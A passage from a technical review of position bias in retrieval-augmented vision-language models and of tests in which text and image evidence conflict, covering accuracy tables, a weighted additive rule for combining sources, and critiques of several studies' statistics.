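Qwen3-VL-8B on E-VQA is the only combination in which the last slot clearly beat the middle one. The difference was 3.0 points with ten passages (interval 0.2 to 5.8) and 5.2 points with twenty (2.6 to 8.0). The researchers made about fifty comparisons and did not correct for the number. The result with twenty passages would still be significant after a correction, but the one with ten would not. With twenty passages, the scores were 66.4% for the first slot, 40.8% for the middle and 46.0% for the last, which form a very lopsided U.

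The authors describe this as a reversal caused by the picture, because on text-only questions the same model scored 3.6 points higher with the relevant passage in the middle than at the end. The text-only questions came from NaturalQuestions, the collection of Google queries used in *Lost in the Middle*. The authors did not test Qwen3-VL-8B on the E-VQA questions without their pictures, so the change of questions could equally explain the reversal.

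Liu, Gu and colleagues conclude from these results that recall@k is the wrong measure for KB-VQA systems. Recall@k ignores where the gold passage ranks within the top k, which clearly matters, but a system can't put a passage first unless it has retrieved it. The experiment had no condition without passages, so it can't show how much a gold passage in a late slot still helps. If the readers answered some questions from memory, the measured gaps understate the effect of position on the other questions.

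### The Dresden error

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked who operates Dresden's main railway station, with the gold passage in slot 9. It named an operator of Munich's underground railway, taking the name from the passage about Munich in slot 0.

The researchers sorted all of this model's InfoSeek errors by where the text of each wrong answer appeared. With the gold passage first, 30% of the 272 errors (about 82) repeated text found in a distractor but not in the gold passage. With the gold passage last, the share rose to 57% of 354 errors (about 200), so the model was mostly taking an answer from the wrong passage rather than failing to find one.

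The Munich passage had two advantages, since it came first and the retriever ranked it highest. To separate them, the researchers kept the gold passage in slot 9 and changed the order of the distractors. One version reversed their ranking, putting the top-ranked distractor in slot 8 and the lowest-ranked one in slot 0. Another shuffled them randomly.

When the model copied from a distractor, it copied from the one in slot 0 in 42.5% of cases, averaged over the two versions. That is 3.8 times the 11.1% expected by chance with nine distractors. It copied from the top-ranked distractor in 11.2% of cases, almost exactly the chance rate. In the reversed order, it copied 73 times from the lowest-ranked distractor, in slot 0, and seven times from the top-ranked one, in slot 8. E-VQA gave the same pattern, with slot 0 at 4.4 times chance.

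These results rule out similarity as the main cause, but it still has some effect. In the random order, a model that ignored similarity would copy from the top-ranked distractor 11.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 18.8% of the time on InfoSeek and 16.8% on E-VQA, about 3.5 and 2.5 standard errors above chance. The average falls to chance only because it includes the reversed order, where the top-ranked distractor was in an unfavourable position and the model used it 3.7% of the time on InfoSeek. The Munich passage probably influenced the model mostly because of its position and slightly because it resembled the correct passage.

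Reordering the distractors did not reliably raise accuracy, and neither did the other changes to the retrieved list that the researchers tried.

### Moving and removing the picture

In the standard prompt, the picture comes before the passages, so the first passage is also the closest to it. If this closeness caused the first passage's advantage, moving the picture to the end should shrink or reverse the gap. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek, the gap grew slightly after the move, from 16.5 to 18.6 points.

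In the other slots, passages did seem to gain a little from being next to the picture. Moving the picture to the end lowered accuracy from 32.3% to 21.8% in the middle slot but only from 28.6% to 25.4% in the last, which left the last slot 3.6 points ahead of the middle.

Removing the picture altogether led the authors to withdraw one of their findings. The version that went through peer review claimed that the multimodal setting makes primacy 2.2 to 4.5 times stronger. It compared the gaps on InfoSeek and E-VQA with gaps on text-only NaturalQuestions, which were 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5.2 for InternVL3-8B and 6.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Reviewers objected that the comparison changed the questions and passages as well as the modality. The authors then ran the matched control, using the same questions and passages with only the picture removed:

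| Reader and benchmark | Gap with the picture | Gap without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InfoSeek | 16.5 points | 22.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, E-VQA | 26.4 points | 29.8 points |
| InternVL3-8B, InfoSeek | 17.9 points | 19.2 points |

The gap widened in all three cases, whereas the original claim required it to shrink. Liu, Gu and colleagues conclude that primacy does not depend on the picture. They do not claim that pictures reduce primacy, because only one of the three increases was statistically significant.

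That conclusion is sound, but some of the primacy in the control's picture-free prompts may reflect a lack of information instead of a bias. Many KB-VQA questions don't name their subject, because the picture identifies it. Without the picture, a reader may have to guess which of ten stations the question is about, and the first passage in a list of search results is a reasonable guess.

This could also help explain why NaturalQuestions gave smaller gaps. A typed search query usually names its subject, which makes it easier to reject a passage about something else. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple test would be to add the subject's name to the KB-VQA questions and see whether the gap narrows.

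The effect of removing the picture also varied with the gold passage's position and the benchmark. On InfoSeek, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4 points with the gold passage first, 15 with it in the middle and 10 with it last. On E-VQA, the change was not statistically clear at any position, so the picture apparently added very little when the model had the passages.

Moving the picture and removing it harmed largely the same questions. With the gold passage in the middle, moving the picture to the end turned 67 correct InfoSeek answers wrong, and removing it turned 66 of those 67 wrong. The causal mask may explain this, because it prevents the model from using the picture when processing passages that come before it.

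The withdrawal is also relevant to the claim in *Who is in the Spotlight* that interaction between modalities intensifies position bias. That claim also rests on comparing different datasets. In the one case where researchers removed only the picture, position bias did not weaken.

### A second correct passage

A steady decline along the list and a special preference for slot 0 both predict a large gap between first and last. They differ in what a second gold passage should be worth. The researchers took 240 InfoSeek questions for which the retriever had found at least two passages containing the answer. They put one or both in a list of ten and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

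| Slots with a gold passage | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 9 | 4 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.8% | 37.5% | 34.6% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The reader scored 9.2 points higher with one gold passage in slot 0 than with two in slots 4 and 9 (interval 4.2 to 14.6). With a gold passage already in slot 0, adding a second in slot 9 raised the score by 2.9 points (interval −0.4 to 6.3, which includes zero). The authors conclude that the reader makes little use of correct evidence placed after the first slot.

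The small gain from a second passage is weaker evidence for this than the advantage of one early passage over two later ones. Across all the InfoSeek questions, the model scored only 9 points higher with the gold passage alone than with it first among ten, so a second copy of the answer could not have raised the score much. This limit does not affect the comparison with two later passages.

Each pair of gold passages came from the same Wikipedia article, so the second passage usually repeated the evidence in the first. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a question requires facts from two different passages. A reader that makes little use of passages after slot 0 should do badly on such questions, because at least one of the required passages must come after that slot.

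### Why one study finds a U-shape and the other primacy

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | *Who is in the Spotlight* | Liu, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions with passages, charts, or pictures paired with paragraphs | Questions about one picture, with text passages |
| Distractors | Same-topic passages, similar charts, or random pairs | Highest-ranked wrong passages from a strong retriever |
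| Items in the prompt | 3, and up to 20 for charts | 3 to 20 |
| Uncertainty | Spread over ten runs, number of questions not stated | Paired bootstrap over about 500 questions |
| First minus middle, k = 3 | 3.3 points on average | 13.4 points on average |
| Last minus middle, k = 3 | 2.2 points on average | −0.1 points on average |

List length can't explain the difference, because with three items the first slot's advantage over the middle was already four times as large on KB-VQA.

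Harder distractors are a more likely explanation. An unrelated passage offers no plausible answer to the question, so placing it first does little harm. A passage about Munich's railways, however, can supply a plausible but wrong answer to a question about Dresden's. The follow-up test in *Who is in the Spotlight* is consistent with this, since PSI fell when unrelated pictures replaced relevant distractors. But neither study varied distractor difficulty on KB-VQA, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

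The two studies disagree less about the end of the list than the terms "U-shape" and "primacy" suggest. In *Who is in the Spotlight*, the recovery at the end averages 1.5 points, excluding GPT-4o's large result on charts. An experiment with 500 questions can easily miss an effect of that size. For Qwen3-VL-8B on InfoSeek with twenty passages, the last slot was 1.0 point better than the middle, with an interval from −1.0 to 3.0. Liu, Gu and colleagues report this as no recovery, but it is also compatible with a recovery of 1.5 points.

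The first slot beat the middle in both datasets, across all twelve rows of one and all six combinations in the other. It also beat the last slot in both when the evidence was text. On the MS-MARCO passages, its lead over the last slot was 1 to 4 points in all four models. The last slot beat the first in only three rows of *Who is in the Spotlight*, and in all three the items included pictures. A developer whose system retrieves text passages therefore has good reason to put the best one first, but the evidence for doing the same with images is mixed.

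### Possible causes

The theory of Wu and colleagues sets the pull of the causal mask towards early tokens against the pull of position encodings towards recent ones. For an encoding that lowers each attention score by an amount m for every token of distance, they show that the influence of a token x places back, after t layers, is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx).

The first factor is a binomial coefficient. It counts the routes by which information can travel x places through the layers, and it grows with both distance and depth. The second factor is the penalty for distance. Their product peaks at

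x* = t / (e^m − 1).

In a network with 28 layers and m = 0.5, the most influential token is about 43 places back, which favours recent text. With m = 0.01, it is about 2,800 places back, so in a shorter prompt the first token has the most influence. Doubling the number of layers doubles these distances. Rotary encoding, which the Qwen models use, penalizes distance much more gently, so this theory suggests that a deep model using it would favour early text.

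The formula has a single peak, so it can produce primacy or recency but not a U-shape. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest where a U-shape could come from. The researchers trained small networks to find the item matching a query among eight labelled items. When the match was equally likely to be in any position in the training examples, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. A U-shape appeared only when the match was always first or last in the training examples and the network had position encodings.

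Residual connections can also produce a U-shaped position bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly each token influenced the next prediction in text models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and found this shape. Their theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 cases where they strengthened or weakened the attention step. However, their main tests used sequences of only 256 tokens.

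Neither theory readily explains the results on KB-VQA. Both describe influence that varies smoothly from token to token, but the readers' accuracy dropped sharply between slot 0 and slot 1 and then barely changed. The first passage is also not at the beginning of the prompt. The advantage seems to be specific to the first item in the list.

The bias may come from training data, since a VLM that has mostly seen single passages, or lists with the best result first, could learn to rely on the first passage. However, *Lost in the Middle* found a U-shaped accuracy curve in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of MPT-30B, so instruction tuning did not create the bias in that model. The number "[1]" before the first passage may also act as a cue. Another possible cause is an attention sink, an early token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

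Liu, Gu and colleagues did not test any of these causes and leave the mechanism open. One simple test would be to remove the numbers. Another would be to put an obviously irrelevant passage in slot 0 and the gold passage in slot 1. If accuracy recovered in this second test, the reader would be favouring the first plausible passage. If it stayed low, the slot itself would be the problem. Separating the effect of the architecture from that of the training data is harder, because it requires changing the attention or retraining the model.

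### Newer and proprietary models

Liu, Gu and colleagues tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The evidence on newer and proprietary models comes from other tasks and shows no single pattern.

In *SynthDocBench*, Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave eight VLMs computer-generated reports averaging 51 pages and asked about charts in the early, middle or late third of each report. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were U-shaped, at 78.8%, 71.7% and 78.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 44.0%, 41.9% and 46.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 41.8% to 34.2% and then 30.1%. Five of the eight models scored lowest on the middle third.

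Verma and colleagues used different questions for each third of the document, between 176 and 237 per third, rather than moving the same chart through it. Accuracy may therefore drop in the middle because those questions are harder. Chance could also explain most of the differences. Gemini's drop from the early to the middle third is about 1.7 standard errors. The clearest drop, from 82.0% to 63.5% for the open model Qwen3.5-VL-122B, is about 4.4 standard errors.

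Li and colleagues did move the evidence in their text-only retrieval tests. Most of the curves were U-shaped, but the gaps were small in large models. The distractors were documents drawn at random from the same dataset, which are much easier to dismiss than the passages in the KB-VQA tests, so the small gaps could be due to easy distractors as much as to better models.

Models of the same generation can also differ sharply. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) describes text-only tests in which models had to find facts placed at different depths of a long prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly accurate at every depth. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the fact was exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a pronounced U-shape, falling to nearly 50% in the middle on questions that needed inference.

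Reasoning before answering may reduce the bias. Li and colleagues found flatter curves for DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning first. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of the cases they classified, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. The Dresden error looks similar. The KB-VQA readers had to answer with a short phrase of at most 32 tokens and no explanation, so they could not compare the passages in writing. Running the same test with a reasoning VLM would show whether the first passage keeps its advantage.

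Much longer lists also remain to be tried on visual questions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MMLongBench*, built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens for 46 VLMs. They placed the gold passage at six evenly spaced positions among Wikipedia distractors in one of their KB-VQA datasets. At about 100 words per passage, the longest prompts hold hundreds of passages. Comparing accuracy across the six positions would extend the test well beyond twenty passages, but without a paired comparison of the first and second slots, it could not show whether accuracy still drops sharply after slot 0.

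## Tests in which text and image disagree

Conflict tests pair a picture with a text that supports a different answer and record which one the model follows. In the best-known of these tests, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025, *Words or Vision*) found that VLMs often follow a false description over the picture itself, which they call "blind faith in text". Later work suggests that much of this behaviour occurs because the text is strong evidence, and that some models follow the text even though they give images more weight.

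### True, false and irrelevant descriptions

The researchers used 5,500 questions about pictures: 1,000 each from VQAv2 (everyday photographs), DocVQA (scanned documents) and MathVista (mathematical problems with figures), and 2,500 about which brand a web page belongs to, given a screenshot. Ten VLMs from 2024 answered each question with the picture alone and then with each of three kinds of added text. A matching text supports the right answer, a corrupted text supports a wrong one, and an irrelevant text has no bearing on the question. In one example, the question is which green vegetable is on a pizza. The matching text mentions slices of green pepper, the corrupted text mentions broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text describes a Kentucky politician's schooling.

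GPT-4o, one of the ten models tested, wrote the matching and corrupted descriptions, and the irrelevant texts are random Wikipedia passages. For the brand questions, the text was the page's own code, and the corrupted version contained an invented brand name. None of these texts came from a retriever. The prompts included a warning that the text might be wrong. The picture is enough to answer every question, so following a false text is an error. In KB-VQA, by contrast, the answer is usually in the passage, and a model that ignored the text would fail.

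To calculate the text preference ratio, Deng and colleagues compared three answers to each question: one from the picture alone, one from the text alone and one from both. They kept only the questions on which the first two differ. The ratio is

text answers / (text answers + image answers),

where a text answer is a combined answer that repeats the text-only one, and an image answer repeats the image-only one. If a model gives the text's answer to 60 of 100 such questions, the image's answer to 20 and some other answer to 20, its ratio is 60/80, or 75%.

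The table shows this ratio for corrupted text, with accuracy on VQAv2 for comparison.

| Model | VQAv2 | DocVQA | MathVista | Brands | VQAv2 accuracy, picture alone | VQAv2 accuracy, corrupted text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% | 78.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% | 69.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
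| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% | 79.5% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74% | 87% | 81% | 41% | 81.0% | 37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 68% | 83% | 68% | 23% | 83.0% | 42.9% |
| Phi3.5 | 74% | 41% | 80% | 50% | 75.7% | 35.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% | 76.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% | 85.5% | 50.8% |

False text lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score on VQAv2 by 51 points but did not lower Claude Sonnet's. Deng and colleagues conclude that open models have a stronger text bias than proprietary ones, but size or general ability could explain the difference just as well. The two small proprietary models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, followed false text more often on VQAv2 than the open Qwen2-VL-7B did.

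The ratio is also sensitive to wording, because it counts two answers as different unless they are identical. Matching text raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 85.5% to 92.8%, yet the model's ratio for that text was only 13%. Text answers alone could produce that gain only if the model's text-only and image-only answers differed on more than half of the questions, which is implausible if both are mostly right. Many of the differences were probably only in wording.

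### Size, relevance and order

Larger models followed false text somewhat less often. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio on VQAv2 fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 68% at 34 billion, but on DocVQA it fell only from 88% to 83%. On VQAv2, the smallest model followed true and false text equally often, while the two larger ones followed true text about 12 percentage points more often than false text.

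The test of relevance comes closest to real retrieval. The researchers ranked passages against the question using BM25, a retrieval score based on shared words. The passages were unrelated to the picture and could not help, but the models followed the higher-ranked ones more often. Molmo-7B-D's ratio was above 10% with the top-ranked passage, compared with 9% for random passages. Looking relevant had a much smaller effect than stating a wrong answer.

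In Phi3.5, the only model in which the researchers varied the order, putting the text before the picture raised the ratio in all three conditions. Instructing Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the picture instead of the text lowered its average ratio only slightly, from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning reduced text bias much more.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from an imbalance in training data. For a VLM trained on N text-only examples and M examples with pictures, they prove an upper limit on the expected error for each kind of input. The limit includes a penalty of ε·M/(N+M) for text-only inputs and ε·N/(N+M) for inputs with pictures, where ε is the largest gap in expected error between the two kinds of data under any setting of the model's parameters. If N is 99 times M, the penalty is 1% of ε for text-only inputs and 99% for inputs with pictures. This gives a reason to suspect the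 training data, but it does not show that they cause the bias, because a higher limit on error does not imply a higher error and the theorem does not cover inputs whose text and picture conflict.

### Stronger evidence or a heavier weight

A model may follow the text because the text is stronger evidence than the image. A description that mentions broccoli gives the answer directly, while in a photograph the model has to find and recognize the vegetable. Even an unbiased model would then often follow the text.

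Several of Deng and colleagues' own results suggest that whether a model follows the text or the image depends partly on how strong its evidence from each is. Qwen2-VL-7B followed false text in 3% of disagreements about brands and 70% of those about mathematics, a difference that a fixed preference for text can't explain. Models also favoured whichever source gave them the more certain answer when they saw it alone. On VQAv2, GPT-4o followed true text in 69% of disagreements but false text in only 27%. When true text and a picture lead to different answers, the model has usually misread the picture, so its visual evidence was probably weak.

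Barua and colleagues tested the objection by varying the strength of both sources. They assembled 2,765 conflicts, of which 2,000 use Deng and colleagues' corrupted texts for VQAv2 and DocVQA. The other 765 are based on RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, with new passages written by Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers blurred each picture by 0 to 32 pixels and replaced 0% to 100% of the passage's words at random. Each change had six levels, giving 36 versions of every conflict. The four models, all open, were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

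With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on scanned documents and towards the text on RealworldQA. On documents, a blur of 2 pixels was enough to shift its preference to the text, presumably because small print becomes illegible first. The shift was more gradual on the other two datasets. These results show that the strength of the evidence affects which source the model follows, but separating this effect from bias requires a model of how the two sources combine.

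### Deriving the rule

The quantity to explain is the preference s, the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer when the model has both sources. Call the text T, the image V and the answers they support a(T) and a(V):

s = log [ P(a(T) | T, V) / P(a(V) | T, V) ].

A positive value favours the text's answer, a negative value favours the image's, and zero is a tie. The question is always in the prompt, so the notation leaves it out. Bayes' rule splits s into two parts:

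s = log [ P(T, V | a(T)) / P(T, V | a(V)) ] + π, where π = log [ P(a(T)) / P(a(V)) ].

The first part measures how much better the two sources together fit the text's answer than the image's answer. The second part, π, is the prior, the model's preference before it has any evidence. For example, if a question asks about the colour of the sky, the prior may favour "blue" over "grey".

The next step assumes that the text and the image are independent pieces of evidence once the answer is fixed. Their joint probability is then the product of two separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

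s = e(T) + e(V) + π.

Here e(T) is the log of how many times more likely the text is under the text's answer than under the image's answer, a(V). The same quantity for the image, e(V), is normally negative because the image supports a(V).

The single-source tests described earlier measure both terms. When the prompt contains only the text, the log-odds are e(T) + π. Subtracting π, the log-odds with no evidence, leaves e(T), and the same subtraction gives the image's term. Adding the two single-source scores without this subtraction would count the prior twice.

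Barua and colleagues then give each source a weight to allow for bias, which completes the rule:

s = β(T)·e(T) + β(V)·e(V) + π.

They estimate the weights once for each model and dataset, while the evidence varies from one conflict to the next. Suppose the text evidence is 3, the image evidence is −2, the prior is 0, and the weights are 0.8 for text and 1.0 for images. Then

s = 0.8 × 3 + 1.0 × (−2) + 0 = 0.4.

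This gives the text's answer a probability of 60%, so the model follows the text even though it weights images more heavily. If scrambling a few words lowers the text evidence to 2, s becomes 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, and the model follows the image instead, with the same weights.

### How well the rule predicts

The researchers fitted the weights on the 11 cells of the grid in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted s for new questions in the other 25 cells, in which both were. R² is the share of the variation in s that a rule explains:

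| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both sources, unweighted | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add both sources, weighted | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted, plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted, with a free prior weight and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

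The weighted rule, with two fitted parameters, explains 69% to 86% of the variation under combinations of damage it was not fitted on. Adding an interaction term, which would let the text count for more or less depending on the image, improves this very little, which supports the assumption of independence. The fifth rule mainly helps Qwen3.5-4B, whose prior has only about half to two thirds of the weight that Bayes' rule implies.

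Barua and colleagues take the picking rule's poor score as evidence that VLMs blend their sources instead of picking one. The comparison is uneven because the weighted rule has two fitted parameters and the picking rule has none. Between the two rules without fitted parameters, adding beats picking by 0.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but by only about 0.03 for the other three models. Most of the improvement comes from the weights, and the paper does not test a picking rule with weights. A better argument for blending is that a random forest, which can learn abrupt switches, raised R² by at most 0.015 when fitted to the whole grid.

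Other experiments have found that models switch between text and image rather than blending them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a test in which an image shows a marker as a blurry blob and a text gives an interval for its position. In all six models, the image counted for more when it was more reliable, as it would for an ideal observer. But 39% to 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. An average that looks like a blend can therefore come from a model that answers from the text on most trials and from the image on the rest. This is compatible with the finding of Barua and colleagues, who measured the probabilities of two fixed answers. Those probabilities can shift gradually even if the final answer comes from one source.

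In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested an additive rule on a different conflict, between a picture and what the model expects to see. One picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For eleven open models, they predicted each choice from the clarity of the picture and the strength of the expectation. The two effects added up with no detectable interaction, and both were statistically clear in ten of the models. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in choices on new items.

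That is far below the figures in the table, although the two measures of fit are not directly comparable. One likely reason is that Vankadaru and DuTell measured clarity by the level of blur, whereas Barua and colleagues measured the evidence each model got from each picture. Two pictures with the same blur can differ greatly in legibility. If this explanation is right, an additive rule can predict a model's answer to a particular question only after someone has measured the evidence for that question.

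Three of Vankadaru and DuTell's models shrink every picture to a small fixed size, which removes most of the blur. Clarity therefore appeared to have almost no effect on these models when the researchers blurred the full-size pictures, with weights between −0.01 and 0.07. The weights rose to between 0.31 and 0.33 when they blurred the pictures at the size the model receives. Barua and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it measures the evidence that remains after blurring.

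Most of this evidence comes from small open models, but Vankadaru and DuTell also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three followed the picture more often when it was clearer.

### The fitted weights

Each group of three figures in the table gives results for DocVQA, VQAv2 and RealworldQA, in that order. The last column is the average strength of the text evidence divided by that of the image evidence, both on clean inputs.

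| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.83 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.59 / 0.59 | 1.06 / 1.45 / 1.44 | 1.4 / 1.4 / 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.54 / 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.56 / 0.68 | 1.4 / 2.0 / 2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.72 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.96 / 1.04 / 1.27 | 1.6 / 1.4 / 3.8 |
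| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.60 / 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.56 | 1.9 / 2.8 / 3.1 |

The text was the stronger evidence for every model on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. The weights given to text and images vary much more between models. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weight images more heavily throughout, Gemma3-4B weights the two almost equally on two datasets, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B favours text.

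Qwen3.5-4B gives images roughly one and a half times the weight of text on both DocVQA and RealworldQA. On DocVQA, its average text evidence of 4.4 and image evidence of −3.0 become contributions of 2.4 and −2.5 after weighting, so the two nearly cancel. On RealworldQA, the contributions are 2.3 and −1.2, and the model follows the text. The difference in behaviour comes almost entirely from how much evidence the model can extract from the images.

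The evidence for a bias towards text is weaker than the table suggests. Random error in a measurement pulls its fitted weight towards zero, so noisy readings of the images would make a model appear to favour text. To check for this, Barua and colleagues refitted the rule to averages over many questions, in which such errors largely cancel. The ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RealworldQA fell from 1.44 to 1.09, and Gemma3-4B's fell from 1.27 to 0.95. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VQAv2 still clearly favoured text, with a ratio of 1.27. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash favoured images almost as much as before.

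In two of the three families that the researchers also tested at a larger size, the bigger model gave text relatively less weight. Gemma3-12B has ratios of 0.80 to 0.90. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the readers in the KB-VQA position tests, has ratios of 0.97 to 1.03, so it weights the two sources almost equally, although its text evidence was still 1.2 to 2.4 times as strong as its image evidence. Qwen3.5-9B has ratios of 0.58 to 0.68, nearly the same as Qwen3.5-4B.

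The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. In a second grid, the researchers blacked out more and more of each picture's pixels and used fluent passages that gave steadily less support to their answer. One passage first names the brand of a skier's skis, and its later versions mention only partial lettering and then a European manufacturer. Weights from the first grid predicted preferences in the second almost as well as newly fitted ones, with R² lower by at most 0.021. The ratio of the weights changed by less than 10% in every case, across the four models and three larger ones. This is good evidence that, within a dataset, the weights describe something stable about how a model combines its sources. The researchers fitted each dataset separately, and the ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-3B differs considerably between DocVQA and VQAv2.

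### Agreement and disagreement with other conflict tests

Zhang and colleagues support the distinction between strength and bias with six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families. They compare the two sources by

2(H(T) − H(V)) / (H(T) + H(V)),

where H(T) and H(V) are the entropies of the model's answers from the text alone and from the image alone. The value is negative when the text gives the more certain answer. To vary it, the researchers made texts that required more steps of reasoning and pictures with up to 70 distracting shapes. As the value rose, the share of text answers fell steadily in all six models.

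Counting how often a model followed the image was a misleading measure of its bias here too. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger inherent bias towards them, because Qwen2-VL was better at reading these images and so found the image the easier source in more of the conflicts. The balance point, at which a model follows both sources equally often, was below zero (a bias towards images) for the Qwen models and near or above zero for the LLaVA models.

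The two methods give different results for Qwen2.5-VL. Its balance point shows a bias towards images, while its fitted weights show a bias towards text or none at all. The difference may come from the test material, since Zhang and colleagues used coloured shapes in their main test and their balance points varied considerably between datasets. A bias measured on one kind of picture may not hold for another, which is a reason to measure it on the material a retrieval system will handle.

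In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat". They asked four 7-billion-parameter models either what the picture showed or what the caption said, so it was clear which source to follow. Some results fit the account based on strength. With a false caption, Qwen2.5-VL correctly named the object in the picture 92% of the time on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but only 35% of the time on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels. Weak visual evidence is a plausible reason for the drop.

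The behaviour of two other models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, is harder to explain. When asked what the caption said, they often named the object in the picture, which Hua and colleagues describe as blind faith in the image. Only the caption is evidence of what the caption said, so a model that understood the question would have no conflicting evidence to weigh. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could identify both the pictured object and the captioned one, and could detect whether they matched. The requested information had therefore reached the later layers, but the models still answered from the image.

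Barua and colleagues suggest that reports of text bias and image bias may both come from the same additive rule with different evidence and weights. That may be true when the question doesn't specify a source. The caption results suggest that the model can also fail to select the specified source. A retrieval system that prompts its reader model to answer only from the passages depends on the model selecting them.

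### Limits of the fitted weights

The weights describe the probabilities of two prepared answers, but users see generated text. To check whether the two agree, Barua and colleagues turned a sample of the conflicts into multiple-choice questions and let the models reason before answering. They asked each question twice with the letters swapped and discarded the 20% to 25% of pairs in which the model changed its answer. In the remaining pairs, the choice agreed with the sign of s in 75% to 82% of cases. Agreement fell to 63% to 69% where the preference was weakest, so reasoning often changes the outcome of a close conflict.

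The form of the answer can also distort the measurement. Gemma3-4B gave almost no probability to answers capitalized differently from how it would write them. Beginning its reply with "The answer is" raised the median combined probability of the two answers, measured at the first token where they differ, from 0.00000003 to 0.6. The researchers used this opening for both Gemma models.

Order is a more serious problem. The image always came before the text, and *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* found that swapping the two can change which one a model follows. Some of the extra weight that Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash appear to give images could therefore be position bias. Refitting the weights with the text first would separate position bias from modality bias.

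The rule has also been fitted only to one picture and one short passage at a time. Its assumption of independence would hold less well for a retrieved list, because two passages from the same Wikipedia article often repeat a fact, which the rule would count twice. The rule would also need weights that depend on an item's position in the list, because a weight for modality alone can't reproduce the first passage's advantage in the KB-VQA tests.

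## The same passage given as text or as an image of text

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim gave 13 VLMs the same passages as text and as images of the text. When given a single passage, most models followed it slightly more often as an image than as text, the reverse of the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported. When two passages in different formats disagreed, their order often mattered more than their format.

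### Finding out what the model already believes

The test needs passages that contradict the model's own answer, because a model that already agrees with a passage gives the same answer whether or not it uses the passage. The researchers first asked each question five times without a passage, as a multiple-choice question that included "none of the above", and kept only the questions that got the same answer all five times. If the model chose "none of the above", they asked for its own answer. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer.

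The questions came from two datasets, ConflictQA and NQ-SWAP. In ConflictQA, language models wrote whole passages supporting rival answers. NQ-SWAP takes real passages from NaturalQuestions and replaces the answer with another name. The researchers rendered the passages as black text on a white background.

The filter left each model with a different subset of ConflictQA's 9,544 questions (4,049 for GPT-4o and 589 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B), so some of the differences between models may come from the questions. It also selects questions that the model answers confidently, whereas retrieval is most useful for questions that the model can't answer without it.

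### The following rate and the normalized gap

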